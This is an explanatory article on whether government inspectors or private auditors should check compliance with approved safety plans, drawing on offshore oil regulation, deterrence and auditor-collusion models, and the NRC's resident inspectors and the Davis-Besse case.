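# Government Inspectors or Independent Auditors: Who Should Check Compliance with Approved Safety Plans

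## Approved safety plans and who checks them

In several dangerous industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil, a company must write down how it will control its hazards before a regulator lets it operate. Once the regulator accepts this document, it becomes an approved safety plan, which the company must follow. Some governments send their own inspectors to check whether it does, some rely on private auditors, and some authorise private bodies to make findings on the regulator's behalf. Governments now face the same choice over the companies that train the most capable AI models. Regulators have not approved most of the safety frameworks these companies have published, which set out how the companies plan to limit catastrophic risks.

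### One clause from draft to enforcement

One line in the safety plan for an imaginary gas platform requires the maintenance crew to test the separator's relief valve every six months. The separator is a pressurized steel vessel that separates gas, oil and water. If the pressure gets too high, the valve should open and release gas to the flare before the vessel ruptures.

The operator's engineers write the clause that requires a test every six months. They list the ways the separator could burst and name the valve as a safeguard. The valve needs regular tests because it can seize with rust or scale and show no outward sign. More frequent tests catch a seized valve sooner, but each one takes labour and may require a shutdown. The engineers choose six months based on their judgement of this particular valve, the gas it is used in and the crew.

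The clause goes into the safety case, the offshore industry's term for a plan combined with the argument that the plan keeps the risk acceptably low. Australia's offshore safety regulations (Australian Government, 2024) require a safety case to contain a description of the facility, a formal safety assessment and a safety management system. The safety case must also cover, among other things, the chain of command, workforce competence and a permit-to-work system, under which nobody starts a risky job without written permission. The valve appears in the description as a piece of equipment, in the assessment as a safeguard against a hazard, and in the management system as a recurring job.

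Plan approval is the regulator's formal acceptance of this document. Before accepting it, assessors can ask why the interval is six months and not three, and can send the draft back. After acceptance, the company must keep to the interval. In Britain, regulation 28 of the UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations* (2015) requires the operator to make sure people follow any procedures in the current safety case that may affect safety or the environment. Failing to do so is a criminal offence, but the operator has a defence if, in the particular circumstances, following the procedure was not in the best interests of safety. Approval also needs renewing. According to the explanatory statement for the Australian Government's regulations (2024), operators must revise a safety case at the end of every five-year period from its first acceptance,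 even if they have revised it in between.

On the platform, the clause becomes a work order that comes up twice a year. A technician isolates the valve, raises the pressure until it opens and writes down the reading. But when the crew is short-handed and the planned shutdown moves, the test slips to month eight.

A checker can look for the lapse in several ways. The quickest is to read the maintenance log. Comparing the log with the tag on the valve, the permit for the job and the technician's own account takes longer, and watching a test takes the longest.

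Companies do break such clauses. The news site Boiling Cold reported in *Regulator slams Jadestone Energy for dangerous corrosion in oil vessel off WA* that Jadestone had inspected a production vessel for corrosion less often than it had promised in its safety case. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA (the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority), gave the company 30 days to show that the vessel would be safe for its workers until it was repaired, and 60 days to produce a plan for fixing the problems. Jadestone also had to get an independent party to confirm that the vessel was safe.

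NOPSEMA can issue an improvement notice, an order to fix a fault. Ignoring one is an offence, according to the regulator's register of *Published directions and notices*. In September 2024 NOPSEMA served one on Esso over late maintenance of wellhead equipment on 28 of 46 wells, and the register lists that notice as complied with. In May 2025 it served another on the drilling contractor Ensco. According to the register, Ensco had not followed the industry standard named in its accepted safety case when assuring the condition of a blowout preventer, the stack of valves that seals a well in an emergency. Energy News Bulletin reported in *NOPSEMA hits Valaris with two more improvement notices* that an earlier notice to Ensco that month had halted Santos's drilling at the Barossa gas field.

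NOPSEMA says it encourages cooperative compliance and takes proportionate enforcement action where necessary. One late valve test would therefore probably lead to an order to catch up. Repeated late tests could lead to stronger action, and the 2024 regulations added civil penalties, infringement notices and injunctions to the options.

### Why each site has its own plan

A single rule for every operator, such as testing all relief valves every six months, would be too lax for a valve in wet, corrosive gas and wasteful for one in clean, dry gas. The operator knows which conditions its valves face, but the regulator mostly does not. Uniform rules are also slow to change, and a company that has complied with all of them can easily stop looking for hazards they don't mention. Britain moved its offshore industry to safety cases on the recommendation of Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988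 Piper Alpha platform fire, in which 167 people died.

This flexibility makes the checker's job harder. An inspector enforcing uniform rules can use the same checklist at every site, but one checking site-specific plans has to read each plan, work out which of its many commitments prevent a disaster, and judge wording much less precise than "every six months", such as a promise to use competent technicians. In NOPSEMA's *OHS Improvement Notice 2092*, on electrical work at the Marlin Complex, the inspector noted that the operator had not kept completed work permits long enough for its own auditors to examine them. The operator had committed to doing this in its safety case, so the inspector had to know the plan to find the fault.

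### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance check determines whether the company does what its plan says, while an adequacy check determines whether following the plan would keep the risk acceptably low. A plant can pass one and fail the other, as some simple arithmetic on the valve shows.

Suppose the valve seizes at random, λ times a year on average, and the crew tests it every T years and frees it if it is stuck. A valve that seizes between two tests stays stuck for half the interval on average, so if seizures are rare, it is stuck for about λ × T/2 of the time. Suppose the engineers assumed one seizure in 25 years (λ = 0.04) and a test every six months (T = 0.5). The chance that the valve is stuck when the pressure rises is then about 0.04 × 0.25, or 1 in 100. Suppose also that the regulator accepted the plan based on that figure.

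If the gas is dirtier than expected and the valve seizes every two and a half years (λ = 0.4), the chance of a stuck valve is about 1 in 10, even though the crew has never missed a test. The plant passes the compliance check, but its plan is inadequate. At a neighbouring plant with very clean gas, the valve seizes once in a century, and the crew tests it every nine months instead of every six. That plant fails the compliance check, although the chance of a stuck valve is only about 1 in 270. The regulator still has reason to act, because the company changed a test interval that only the regulator should approve.

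The regulator checks whether the plan is adequate at approval and again at each revision. Between those reviews, the compliance checker is often the outsider best placed to notice that one of the plan's assumptions no longer holds, for example that a valve will work when it has stuck in three of its last four tests. A checker who only has to confirm that the four tests took place will record that they did, without having to report that the valve stuck.

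### Five arrangements

Many of the terms for checking come from international standards for conformity assessment. The law professor Lesley McAllister set them out in *Harnessing Private Regulation* (2014), an article based on *Third-Party Programs Final Report* (2012), which she wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Inspection means examining a design, product, process or installation and deciding whether it meets the requirements. Auditing means reviewing whether an organisation complies, and in practice auditors rely heavily on the organisation's systems and records. In certification, an outside body states that something meets the requirements and monitors it so that the statement stays true. An inspector would examine the valve itself, an auditor would review the system meant to schedule its tests, and a certifier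 would vouch for that system and return to check it again.

These words describe the work. There are five common arrangements for who does it and for whom. An agency inspector is a government employee whose findings can lead directly to enforcement. A third-party auditor is a private person or firm separate from both the company and the regulator. Either of them may hire the auditor, and the table treats these as two arrangements because the difference matters a great deal. A delegated checker is a private body or company employee whom the regulator has authorised to make findings on its behalf. Most large operators also have internal auditors. The table gives the typical case for each arrangement, but particular laws differ.

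| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency inspector | The agency | Taxpayers, or industry through fees | The agency and the company | The agency |
| Auditor hired by the regulator | The regulator | The regulator, sometimes recovering the cost from the company | The regulator first | The regulator, acting on the report |
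| Auditor hired by the company | The company, often from an approved list | The company | The company first; the regulator if the rules demand it | The regulator, often after its own follow-up |
| Delegated checker | The regulator authorises; the company often picks or employs | The company | The company and, on file or on request, the regulator | The checker can refuse approval; the regulator does the rest |
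| Internal auditor | Company management | The company | Management; the regulator on request | Management |

When American agencies use third parties to check compliance, the regulated companies generally hire and pay those third parties, according to the Administrative Conference's *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), the recommendation that grew out of McAllister's report. The Conference added that agencies generally cannot or do not delegate their regulatory authority to them. The private body performs a technical task, and the agency relies on the result when it enforces the law.

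### The case for government inspectors

The first issue is authority. An agency inspector who finds the valve test overdue can start enforcement based on that finding. A private auditor usually cannot, and the auditor's report may not be sufficient evidence for anyone else to start it. McAllister describes a programme in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accredits private inspectors for medical-device factories. When one of them reports a possible violation, the FDA has to send its own staff to collect the evidence for formal action, so the most important checks happen twice.

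Supporters of public inspection also point to divided loyalty. An auditor hired by a company works for both the company and the agency, but only the company pays. Private auditors also give the agency more people to supervise. The US Environmental Protection Agency chose to verify companies' greenhouse-gas reports itself. According to McAllister, private verification might have added three to six months, and the agency would still have had to review the data afterwards for consistency. She argues that the agency should keep full control where preventing a particular outcome is paramount. Running and overseeing a private scheme rigorous enough for such a risk can cost more than inspecting directly.

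### The case for private auditors

An inspector's authority has little effect at facilities that are never inspected. McAllister reports that the FDA had about 1,000 inspectors for 421,000 registered food facilities and that they visited 6 per cent of these in 2010. Foreign factories making medium-risk medical devices could reportedly expect an FDA inspection once every 27 years. Private checkers can visit every facility on a schedule, including in countries where the agency has no staff, and the industry pays for the visits. Managers also tend to behave better when they expect an outside observer.

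Private checking can also be quick. The US Federal Communications Commission lets private bodies certify radio equipment. Applications rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 13,645 in 2011, when private certifiers handled all but 218, while the commission's staff for this work stayed at roughly seven to ten people. This doesn't settle whether private checking would suit platforms, because radio equipment is easy to measure against a common standard.

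The evidence that independent auditors are more skilled than government inspectors is mixed. A firm that tests valves for a hundred operators has probably seen more seized valves than any inspector has. But in a trial with imported farmed shrimp, FDA staff observed 28 private audits, and in only four did the auditor show an understanding of how to identify and control the product's hazards. Some of the certification firms were applying other countries' standards. The trial was small and its six firms were new to the task, and after a separate pilot with Canada on medical devices, the FDA was confident that qualified auditors could do the work. Training seems to explain much of the difference. McAllister reports two other weaknesses in food auditing that would matter a good deal on a platform. Auditors often check a supplier's records instead of its practices, and even with a long checklist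 they can miss a serious risk that isn't on it.

### What the Administrative Conference recommended

The Administrative Conference advised agencies to compare private checking with direct inspection case by case, considering whether private checking would work for the standard in question, what it would cost both sides, whether a healthy market of checkers could develop, and whether the agency could afford to supervise them. An agency that chooses private checking should make the scheme more rigorous and independent where the risk is higher. For example, it can require strict accreditation, disclosure of conflicts of interest, a change of auditor after a set number of assessments, and reports sent directly to the agency. The agency should also audit a sample of the assessments and be ready to expel bad checkers.

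McAllister is more cautious than the recommendation about severe risks. The Conference considers severity when an agency designs a private scheme, but does not list it among the factors for deciding whether to have one. McAllister counts high stakes as a reason against having private checking in the first place, along with standards that are hard to measure. By her test, private auditors are suited well enough to checking a term like "every six months" but poorly suited to checking "competent technicians". Her evidence comes from eight federal programmes, most of which measure products against common standards, so it applies only partly to site-specific plans.

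Government practice is consistent with her caution. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies were more involved where the potential harm to outsiders was high, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. This pattern is evidence of what governments choose, but it doesn't show what keeps people safe, because the study did not measure whether the regimes worked.

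McAllister (2012), a law-review article, argued that private checking requires well-designed rules and strong government oversight. That oversight is easy to underfund. The US organic-food programme relies on private certifiers and had nine staff in 2007. Government auditors who examined the programme in 2010 found that five of its 44 foreign certifiers had never had the required on-site review, and that another 24 had waited more than two years for theirs.

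## How checking deters a breach

Suppose the manager of the imaginary gas platform knows that the relief valve is due for its six-monthly test, which requires stopping production. Skipping the test would save the company money. An economist would expect the manager to weigh that saving against how much the company would lose if it were caught and how likely that is. This is a crude picture of how managers think, but it helps show where each kind of checker is weak and how much government oversight private auditors need.

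### The company's choice

Call the company's gain from the breach B. Call the sanction S, meaning everything the company loses once a report reaches the regulator, including fines, lost production under a stop order and damage to its reputation. S is an average, so it already allows for reports on which the regulator does nothing. Before the company pays S, a checker has to look at the breach (chance q), notice it (chance d) and report it (chance r). Each chance assumes that the previous step has happened, so the chance of all three is q × d × r. A company that commits the breach gains B and can expect to lose q × d × r × S. The breach does not pay when

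q × d × r × S > B

The reasoning goes back to *Crime and Punishment*, an essay by the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968 (Becker, 1974). Becker treated law-breaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and resources. He needed only the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Splitting that probability into three steps helps here because inspectors and auditors tend to fall short at different ones.

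The figures in the table are purely illustrative. They assume a sanction of $10 million and a gain of $2 million.

| Checker | q | d | r | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency inspector | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | $1.14 million | No |
| Auditor hired by the company | 1 | 0.8 | 0.12 | $0.96 million | No |
| The same auditor, reporting more honestly | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $6.4 million | Yes |

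The inspector visits one site in five and reports nearly every lapse noticed there. The auditor visits every site and is better at spotting problems with valves, but wants next year's contract and reports only about one in eight of the lapses noticed.

With these stakes, a breach is unprofitable once the chance of a sanction exceeds 1 in 5. The auditor passes that threshold when r exceeds 0.25. Better training or greater honesty can't bring the inspector above it, because even if d and r are both 1, visiting one site in five gives an expected penalty of exactly $2 million and the company breaks even. The agency would have to visit more than 35 per cent of sites or raise the sanction above about $17.5 million.

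After a single late test, the regulator would probably only order the company to do the test. S is then roughly the cost of the test, which is what the company saved by skipping it. The order gets the valve tested, but the company loses almost nothing by waiting for the order.

Raising the fine is cheaper than sending more inspectors. Halving the visits and doubling the fine leaves the expected penalty unchanged, and Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. He also saw that this could fail because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, and because people who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that offenders did like risk, although crimes such as burglary and car theft are weak evidence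 about companies. In a later lecture, Becker added that the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people.

### The auditor's choice

The auditor in the table deters the breach or fails to, depending only on r, and r is the auditor's own decision. Reporting the overdue test may cost the auditor the client. Call the future fees at stake F. Leaving the test out of the report keeps the fees but carries the risk of a back-check, in which the regulator sends someone else to the same site. If b is the chance of a back-check and L is what the auditor loses when one exposes the false report, telling the truth pays when

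b × L > F

With fees of $0.5 million and a loss of $2 million, b has to be above 0.25, so the regulator must back-check more than a quarter of the sites where auditors report no problem. This assumes that clients always drop an honest auditor. If they did so only 40% of the time, the expected loss of fees would fall to $0.2 million, and back-checking more than 10% of those sites would be enough. If clients had no say in who audits them, F would be close to zero and even rare back-checks would work.

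The calculation also assumes that a back-check always uncovers the truth. Suppose instead that the back-checker is the inspector from the table, who notices and reports 57 per cent of lapses. The agency then has to back-check 44 of every 100 sites to keep the auditors honest (0.25 ÷ 0.57). Without auditors, it could deter the breach by inspecting 36 of every 100 sites itself (0.2 ÷ 0.57). Private auditing therefore adds to the agency's visits, because the auditor's temptation (F/L = 0.25) is greater than the company's (B/S = 0.2).

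Agencies can often change this by striking an auditor off their approved list, which takes away the fees from every client, whereas one client controls only its own fees. If those lost fees came to $10 million, F/L would drop to 0.05, and nine back-checks per 100 sites would be enough. If r then rose to 0.8, the company would face an expected penalty of $6.4 million, whereas 36 direct inspections would barely raise it above $2 million. The threat has to be believable, though, and an agency with only three approved firms may hesitate to strike one off.

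### Collusion between the checker and the company

A company can offer an auditor more than the next contract. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published as an article in 1986, analyses this problem using a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In safety regulation, these are the regulator, the company and the checker.

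If the principal can see all payments between the supervisor and the worker, paying the supervisor a fixed wage is enough to get honest reports, because the supervisor has no reason to lie. Hidden payments can give the supervisor a reason. In Tirole's example, a production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the principal sees only whether the goods arrive. If the principal cuts pay when the engineer reports many faults, the worker and the engineer both do better by agreeing on a low count and sharing what they save. The principal then learns nothing from the engineer's reports, so hiring the engineer has no benefit.

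The result is less extreme if the principal can observe something about quality directly and pay the supervisor according to it. A manufacturer can do this by counting returned goods. A regulator of major hazards has much less evidence of quality, because a platform with a neglected valve can run for years without an accident.

Tirole noted that the hidden rewards checkers receive are mostly not money. Defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and foremen who cover for their workers get less trouble from them. Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep. The company also knows roughly what the checker saw, so it can tell whether the checker kept quiet as agreed, while the regulator usually can't. Tirole described some of his evidence as casual. His examples included regulators who become too sympathetic to the industry, so the theory also applies to government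 inspectors.

It also helps explain some common precautions, such as moving supervisors between jobs, bringing in outsiders for short assignments and writing rules that leave supervisors little discretion. Strict rules are awkward for approved safety plans, because a checker needs discretion to judge whether a technician is competent. Tirole did not think independent checkers solve the problem either. He pointed out that countries with special police to check the police still face the question, "Who will take care of the caretakers?"

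*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a form of collusion besides misreporting, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. An auditor who never opens the valve's test record has no finding to suppress, so this lowers d in the formula instead of r. It is probably also harder to punish, because a back-check that finds the overdue test doesn't easily show whether the auditor was corrupt or careless.

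In Kessler's model (*Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, 2004), auditing more often makes no difference if a colluding auditor can conceal evidence but not forge it. If the auditor can forge it, the principal gains from both more frequent and more accurate audits. A maintenance log is easy to forge, so the platform is closer to the case in which frequency matters.

Collusion also weakens the argument for very large fines. Once the auditor in the example has noticed the breach, silence is worth up to $10 million to the company, five times what the breach earned. If the regulator doubles the fine, silence is worth up to $20 million, so raising S in the formula can lower r. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models this with shareholders who use auditors to check on a manager. A heavier punishment allows the manager to offer a larger bribe, which makes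 collusion cost more to prevent, so the shareholders do best with less than the maximum deterrent.

Under the auditor's condition, if the company adds $1 million of consulting work to the $0.5 million in fees, the auditor will stay honest only if the chance of a back-check rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Once the total reaches $2 million, no number of back-checks is enough, and only a larger L will help.

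Kofman and Lawarree also compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. They found that the best contract may involve sending in external auditors at random. An auditor hired by the company resembles their internal auditor, even if it is legally separate from the company, and an agency's back-checker resembles their external one, so their result is the theoretical case for combining the two. But they assumed that the external auditor is honest, so their model can't show whether government inspectors would be.

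The back-checks also have to take place. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) studied a principal who cannot commit in advance to auditing, and found that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless even when the sanctions for fraud are very stiff. Back-checks are easy to cut when every report is clean, and the US organic-food programme let required reviews of its foreign certifiers lapse for years.

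A regulator could instead pay auditors to be honest, for example by making up the fees they lose. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) argues that the principal, here the regulator, can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to reward both. Suppose the regulator pays $0.5 million for each reported breach, and only one auditor in ten would otherwise have kept quiet. It then pays $5 million for every ten reports, nine of which it would have received anyway. For minor breaches, it may be cheaper to put up with some collusion.

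### When a second check helps

Suppose the inspector and the less honest auditor from the table both check the platform. The inspector has a 0.886 chance of letting the breach through, and the auditor has a 0.904 chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that both let it through is 0.886 × 0.904, or about 0.801. The company then faces a 0.199 chance of a sanction and an expected penalty of $1.99 million. Combining the two weak checks nearly doubles the expected penalty, but it remains just below the $2 million gain. Adding the inspector to the more honest auditor raises the expected penalty by less, from $6.4 million to about $6.8 million.

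Checkers often miss the same breaches. If two checkers each notice 80 per cent of late tests and their errors are independent, both miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But if both rely on the same maintenance log, and the 20 per cent they miss are cases where a technician recorded a test that never took place, they miss the same cases and the second checker adds nothing. If false entries account for only half of each checker's misses and the other misses are independent, the pair notices 89 per cent. Adding more people to read the log cannot raise this above 90 per cent, because they would all miss the false entries.

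McAllister found that food auditors often check records instead of practices, which suggests that two audits of the same supplier may be worth little more than one. The second checker should therefore look at different evidence from the first, by examining the tag on a valve, talking to a technician alone or watching a test.

Two checkers can also fail together because the same company has bribed both. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, assumed that every supervisor would take a bribe if it left them better off. Their simplest remedy is to send two supervisors at once. If the reports differ, the regulator rewards the one who told the truth and punishes the liar. Suppose that hiding the truth is worth $2 million to the company, so it can offer each supervisor at most $1 million. If the reward and the punishment are both above $1 million, each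 supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. This works only if the two can't talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if they repeatedly work together.

Sending two supervisors everywhere is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked what happens if the second one goes only some of the time. If each supervisor expects the other to be honest, the condition for honesty is much the same as for the auditor above, in that the bribe has to be smaller than the chance of a second visit times the punishment. But if each expects the other to take the bribe, neither risks punishment, because nobody will expose the false report. Even an unlimited punishment can't rule this outcome out as long as the reward for exposing a liar is no more than the profit the company is hiding.

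Their solution is to tell the second supervisor, on only some visits, that someone has already been there and reported no problem. A supervisor who has been told this knows that exposing the false report would earn a reward, and will demand a bribe that the company can't afford. The company doesn't know which supervisors have been told. The scheme is ingenious, but it would be hard to run on an offshore platform where the crew remembers who came last month. Most regulators will have to find back-checkers whom the company can't bribe.

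### Mistakes, learning and very large harms

The formula treats every breach as a decision, but many breaches are mistakes, like the valve test that wasn't done on time because the crew was short-handed. A penalty may lead the company to keep a better schedule, but it can't deter a lapse that nobody chose. In these cases, a check is useful mainly because it finds the stuck valve sooner.

Checkers may also wrongly sanction a company that follows its plan. If the chance of this is a, complying no longer avoids the whole expected penalty, and the condition becomes (q × d × r − a) × S > B. For the more honest auditor in the table, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent lowers the deterrent from $6.4 million to $5.9 million. A rate of 50 per cent lowers it to $1.4 million, which makes the breach profitable again.

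The formula also leaves out the value of what people learn during a visit. An inspector who has seen the same type of valve seize on other platforms can warn the crew, which is useful even if S is zero. The inspector may also notice signs that the plan itself is inadequate. Heavy sanctions can limit this learning, because a crew that fears them has good reason not to disclose its problems.

The formula doesn't include the harm from an accident. To deter a breach, the sanction has to be large compared with the company's gain, but it can be far smaller than the damage. However, a company can't lose more than it owns. If the inspector in the table is the only checker, deterrence needs a sanction of about $17.5 million, which an operator worth $15 million couldn't pay. Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model has a similar limit, because its auditors are useful only if the manager's liability is high.

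Becker added up the damage from offences and the costs of catching and punishing offenders, and looked for the lowest total. This usually means tolerating some offences. A regulator can accept that for late paperwork, but hardly for a relief valve whose failure could kill everyone on the platform, because no fine would make good the loss. For a hazard like that, the checker needs to find the stuck valve, and the regulator needs the power to stop production, before the pressure rises.

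## Government inspectors and the risk of capture

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial nuclear power plants in the United States and can order a reactor to shut down. It keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. Unlike many private auditors, these inspectors don't depend on the plant's managers to renew a contract. The industry still covers most of the cost, because the NRC has to recover as much of its budget as it can through fees, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). However, plants cannot choose their inspectors, even though they pay these fees.

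The main worry about government inspectors is capture, in which a checker comes to serve the company it checks, or someone else with power over the checker, instead of the public. This can happen in different ways, which need different remedies. An inspector may overlook a fault in the hope of getting a job with the company. An inspector who has worked beside the crew for years may come to trust them and stop checking carefully. Or an inspector may report a fault, but a manager or politician may decide that the agency will not act on it.

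### Resident inspectors

In the early 1970s, federal inspectors travelled to nuclear plants from regional offices. They had little time on site and had to trust the company's records, as the NRC explained when it proposed stationing inspectors at the plants. A trial began in 1974, and the NRC posted its first 20 resident inspectors in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC sped up the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

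Each operating nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors. According to an early NRC report to Congress, residents inspected without an escort and retrieved documents without help. A plant's crew sees the residents most days, so it has less opportunity to tidy up for them than a gas platform's crew has before an inspector's helicopter lands. Residents check, among other things, that valves close, pumps run and backup electrical equipment can supply power. Specialists from the regional offices make longer, deeper inspections of subjects such as engineering design, radiation, security and fire protection.

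### How the NRC grades a finding

Residents and specialists work within the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in 2000. The system it replaced had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective, according to a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). Under the current system, every plant receives the same baseline inspections however well it performs. Inspectors check samples of equipment and work. The fire protection procedure, for example, called for 16 to 24 samples, and in 2026 the staff proposed lowering that to 12 to 20. Companies also report performance indicators, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly.

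An inspector who finds a fault discusses it with a supervisor, and they decide whether it is more than minor. The company has to correct it either way, but minor faults generally stay out of the NRC's public reports. The NRC gives each of the others a colour based on its importance to safety. For reactor equipment, it usually measures this by how much the fault added to the yearly chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt.

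| Colour | Added chance of core damage, per reactor per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The company fixes it; no extra inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the problem and its cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A wide review of the plant, and possibly an order to shut down |

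Suppose a backup pump is broken for 30 days, during which the chance of core damage is 60 in a million per year above normal. Averaged over the year, the fault adds 60 × 30/365, or about 5 in a million, so the finding is White. If a resident inspector had noticed the broken pump after three days, the fault would have added only about 0.5 in a million and the finding would have been Green. A good inspector can therefore report only Green findings for an entire career, so it is hard to judge inspectors by the seriousness of what they report.

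Several findings at once lead to a stronger response than a single finding. Most plants have no findings above Green. At the end of 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors in the system were in the top performance category, and the other five had one or two matters of low safety significance to resolve, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

### Rules to keep residents independent

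In 1980, Congress raised the concern that frequent contact with a plant's employees might cost resident inspectors their objectivity (NRC, 1999). The NRC discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and they must disclose any existing relationships with those employees, according to an NRC (2022) guide for the public. Certain NRC employees are not allowed to own shares in nuclear companies. Eleven employees recently reported owning such shares, but the inspector general found no evidence that they had worked substantially on matters involving those companies.

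The NRC also limits how long a resident can stay at one plant. In the early 1980s it planned to move residents at least every five years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* that a forced move would cost a resident an average of $7,700 beyond what the government reimbursed. The NRC had not yet forced anyone to move, because it feared that many would resign. GAO recommended using other ways to assess objectivity, and the NRC added some to its policy.

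By 1997 residents were less experienced on average than before, and the share leaving the programme had risen in each of the previous four years, according to an NRC paper (NRC, 1997). That year the limit rose from five years to seven. In 1998 the commissioners decided that the budget did not allow a return to five, according to their instructions to staff (NRC, 1998). In September 2025 they extended the limit to ten years because the posts were still hard to fill, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025).

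The NRC gave mostly staffing reasons for these extensions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported to Congress that, in the latest case, the staff also concluded that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. The inspector general had earlier investigated a complaint about a resident inspector who returned for a second posting with the same company. The posting broke no rule, but the NRC's guidance was inconsistent, because one document set a firm seven-year limit and a newer one allowed exceptions.

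When the NRC moves a resident inspector after a few years, the replacement has to learn which pumps give trouble and which supervisors explain problems away. The NRC tracks its residents' experience and turnover, but those figures do not measure what a newcomer misses. Research on another agency suggests that staying too long also has drawbacks. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared the FDA's inspections of medical-device factories with later product recalls and found that inspection results predicted recalls less well as the same investigator returned to a factory. Those investigators visited occasionally rather than working on site, so the result doesn't show whether seven or ten years is too long for an NRC resident.

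Specialist inspectors from outside the plant can catch problems that a resident inspector has grown used to. A longer posting is therefore less risky when specialists visit often, but the NRC has recently lengthened postings while cutting those visits.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a hole beside it about the size of a pineapple. The lid is a dome of carbon steel more than six inches thick, lined with stainless steel, and the control-rod mechanisms pass through it in nozzles. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the cracks, and the acid had eaten all the way through the carbon steel. Only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If it had burst, the plant would have needed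 its emergency pumps to keep the fuel from melting. Analysts later estimated for the NRC that the lining could have held for another two to thirteen months.

There had been signs for years. Boric acid had built up on the lid and on the air coolers inside the containment building. Rust particles clogged the radiation monitors' filters, which staff had to change far more often than usual. During a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, engineers photographed rust-red deposits running down from the lid, and the company restarted the reactor without removing all of them. A 2003 investigation by the NRC's inspector general found that a resident inspector had reviewed the company's report on the deposits in April 2000 but had not recognised what the deposits meant or alerted a supervisor.

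A separate concern nearly led the NRC to find the hole sooner. In early 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina discovered cracks running around some of its nozzles, which could have let a nozzle break off. That August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. FirstEnergy responded with its own risk estimates and an account of its past inspections, and the NRC agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

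The inspector general's *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) concluded that the decision to wait owed much to a wish to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. It also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting down a plant, when the proper test was whether the agency still had reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the report's account of the decision.

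In *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues Related to the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant's Shutdown* (2004), GAO concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion but had inaccurate and incomplete information from its inspections and its assessments of the company. The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so it used guidance written for changes to a licence and did not always follow it. According to GAO, the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, yet still above the level the agency generally accepts.

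Neither investigation blamed bribes or promises of jobs. The resident inspector at Davis-Besse had access to the evidence but failed to understand it, so a stricter rule on social contact would probably not have helped. Better training or a visit by a corrosion specialist might have. The NRC also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, which made the warning signs easier to discount.

The postponement was a separate failure and is stronger evidence of capture. The managers who agreed to it did not know about the hole, but they knew the nozzles might be cracked, and they gave weight to what an early shutdown would cost the company. They worked at headquarters, so limits on resident inspectors' postings did not apply to them. A private auditor who recommended closing the plant in December would have had to convince the same managers.

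### The industry's own reviewers

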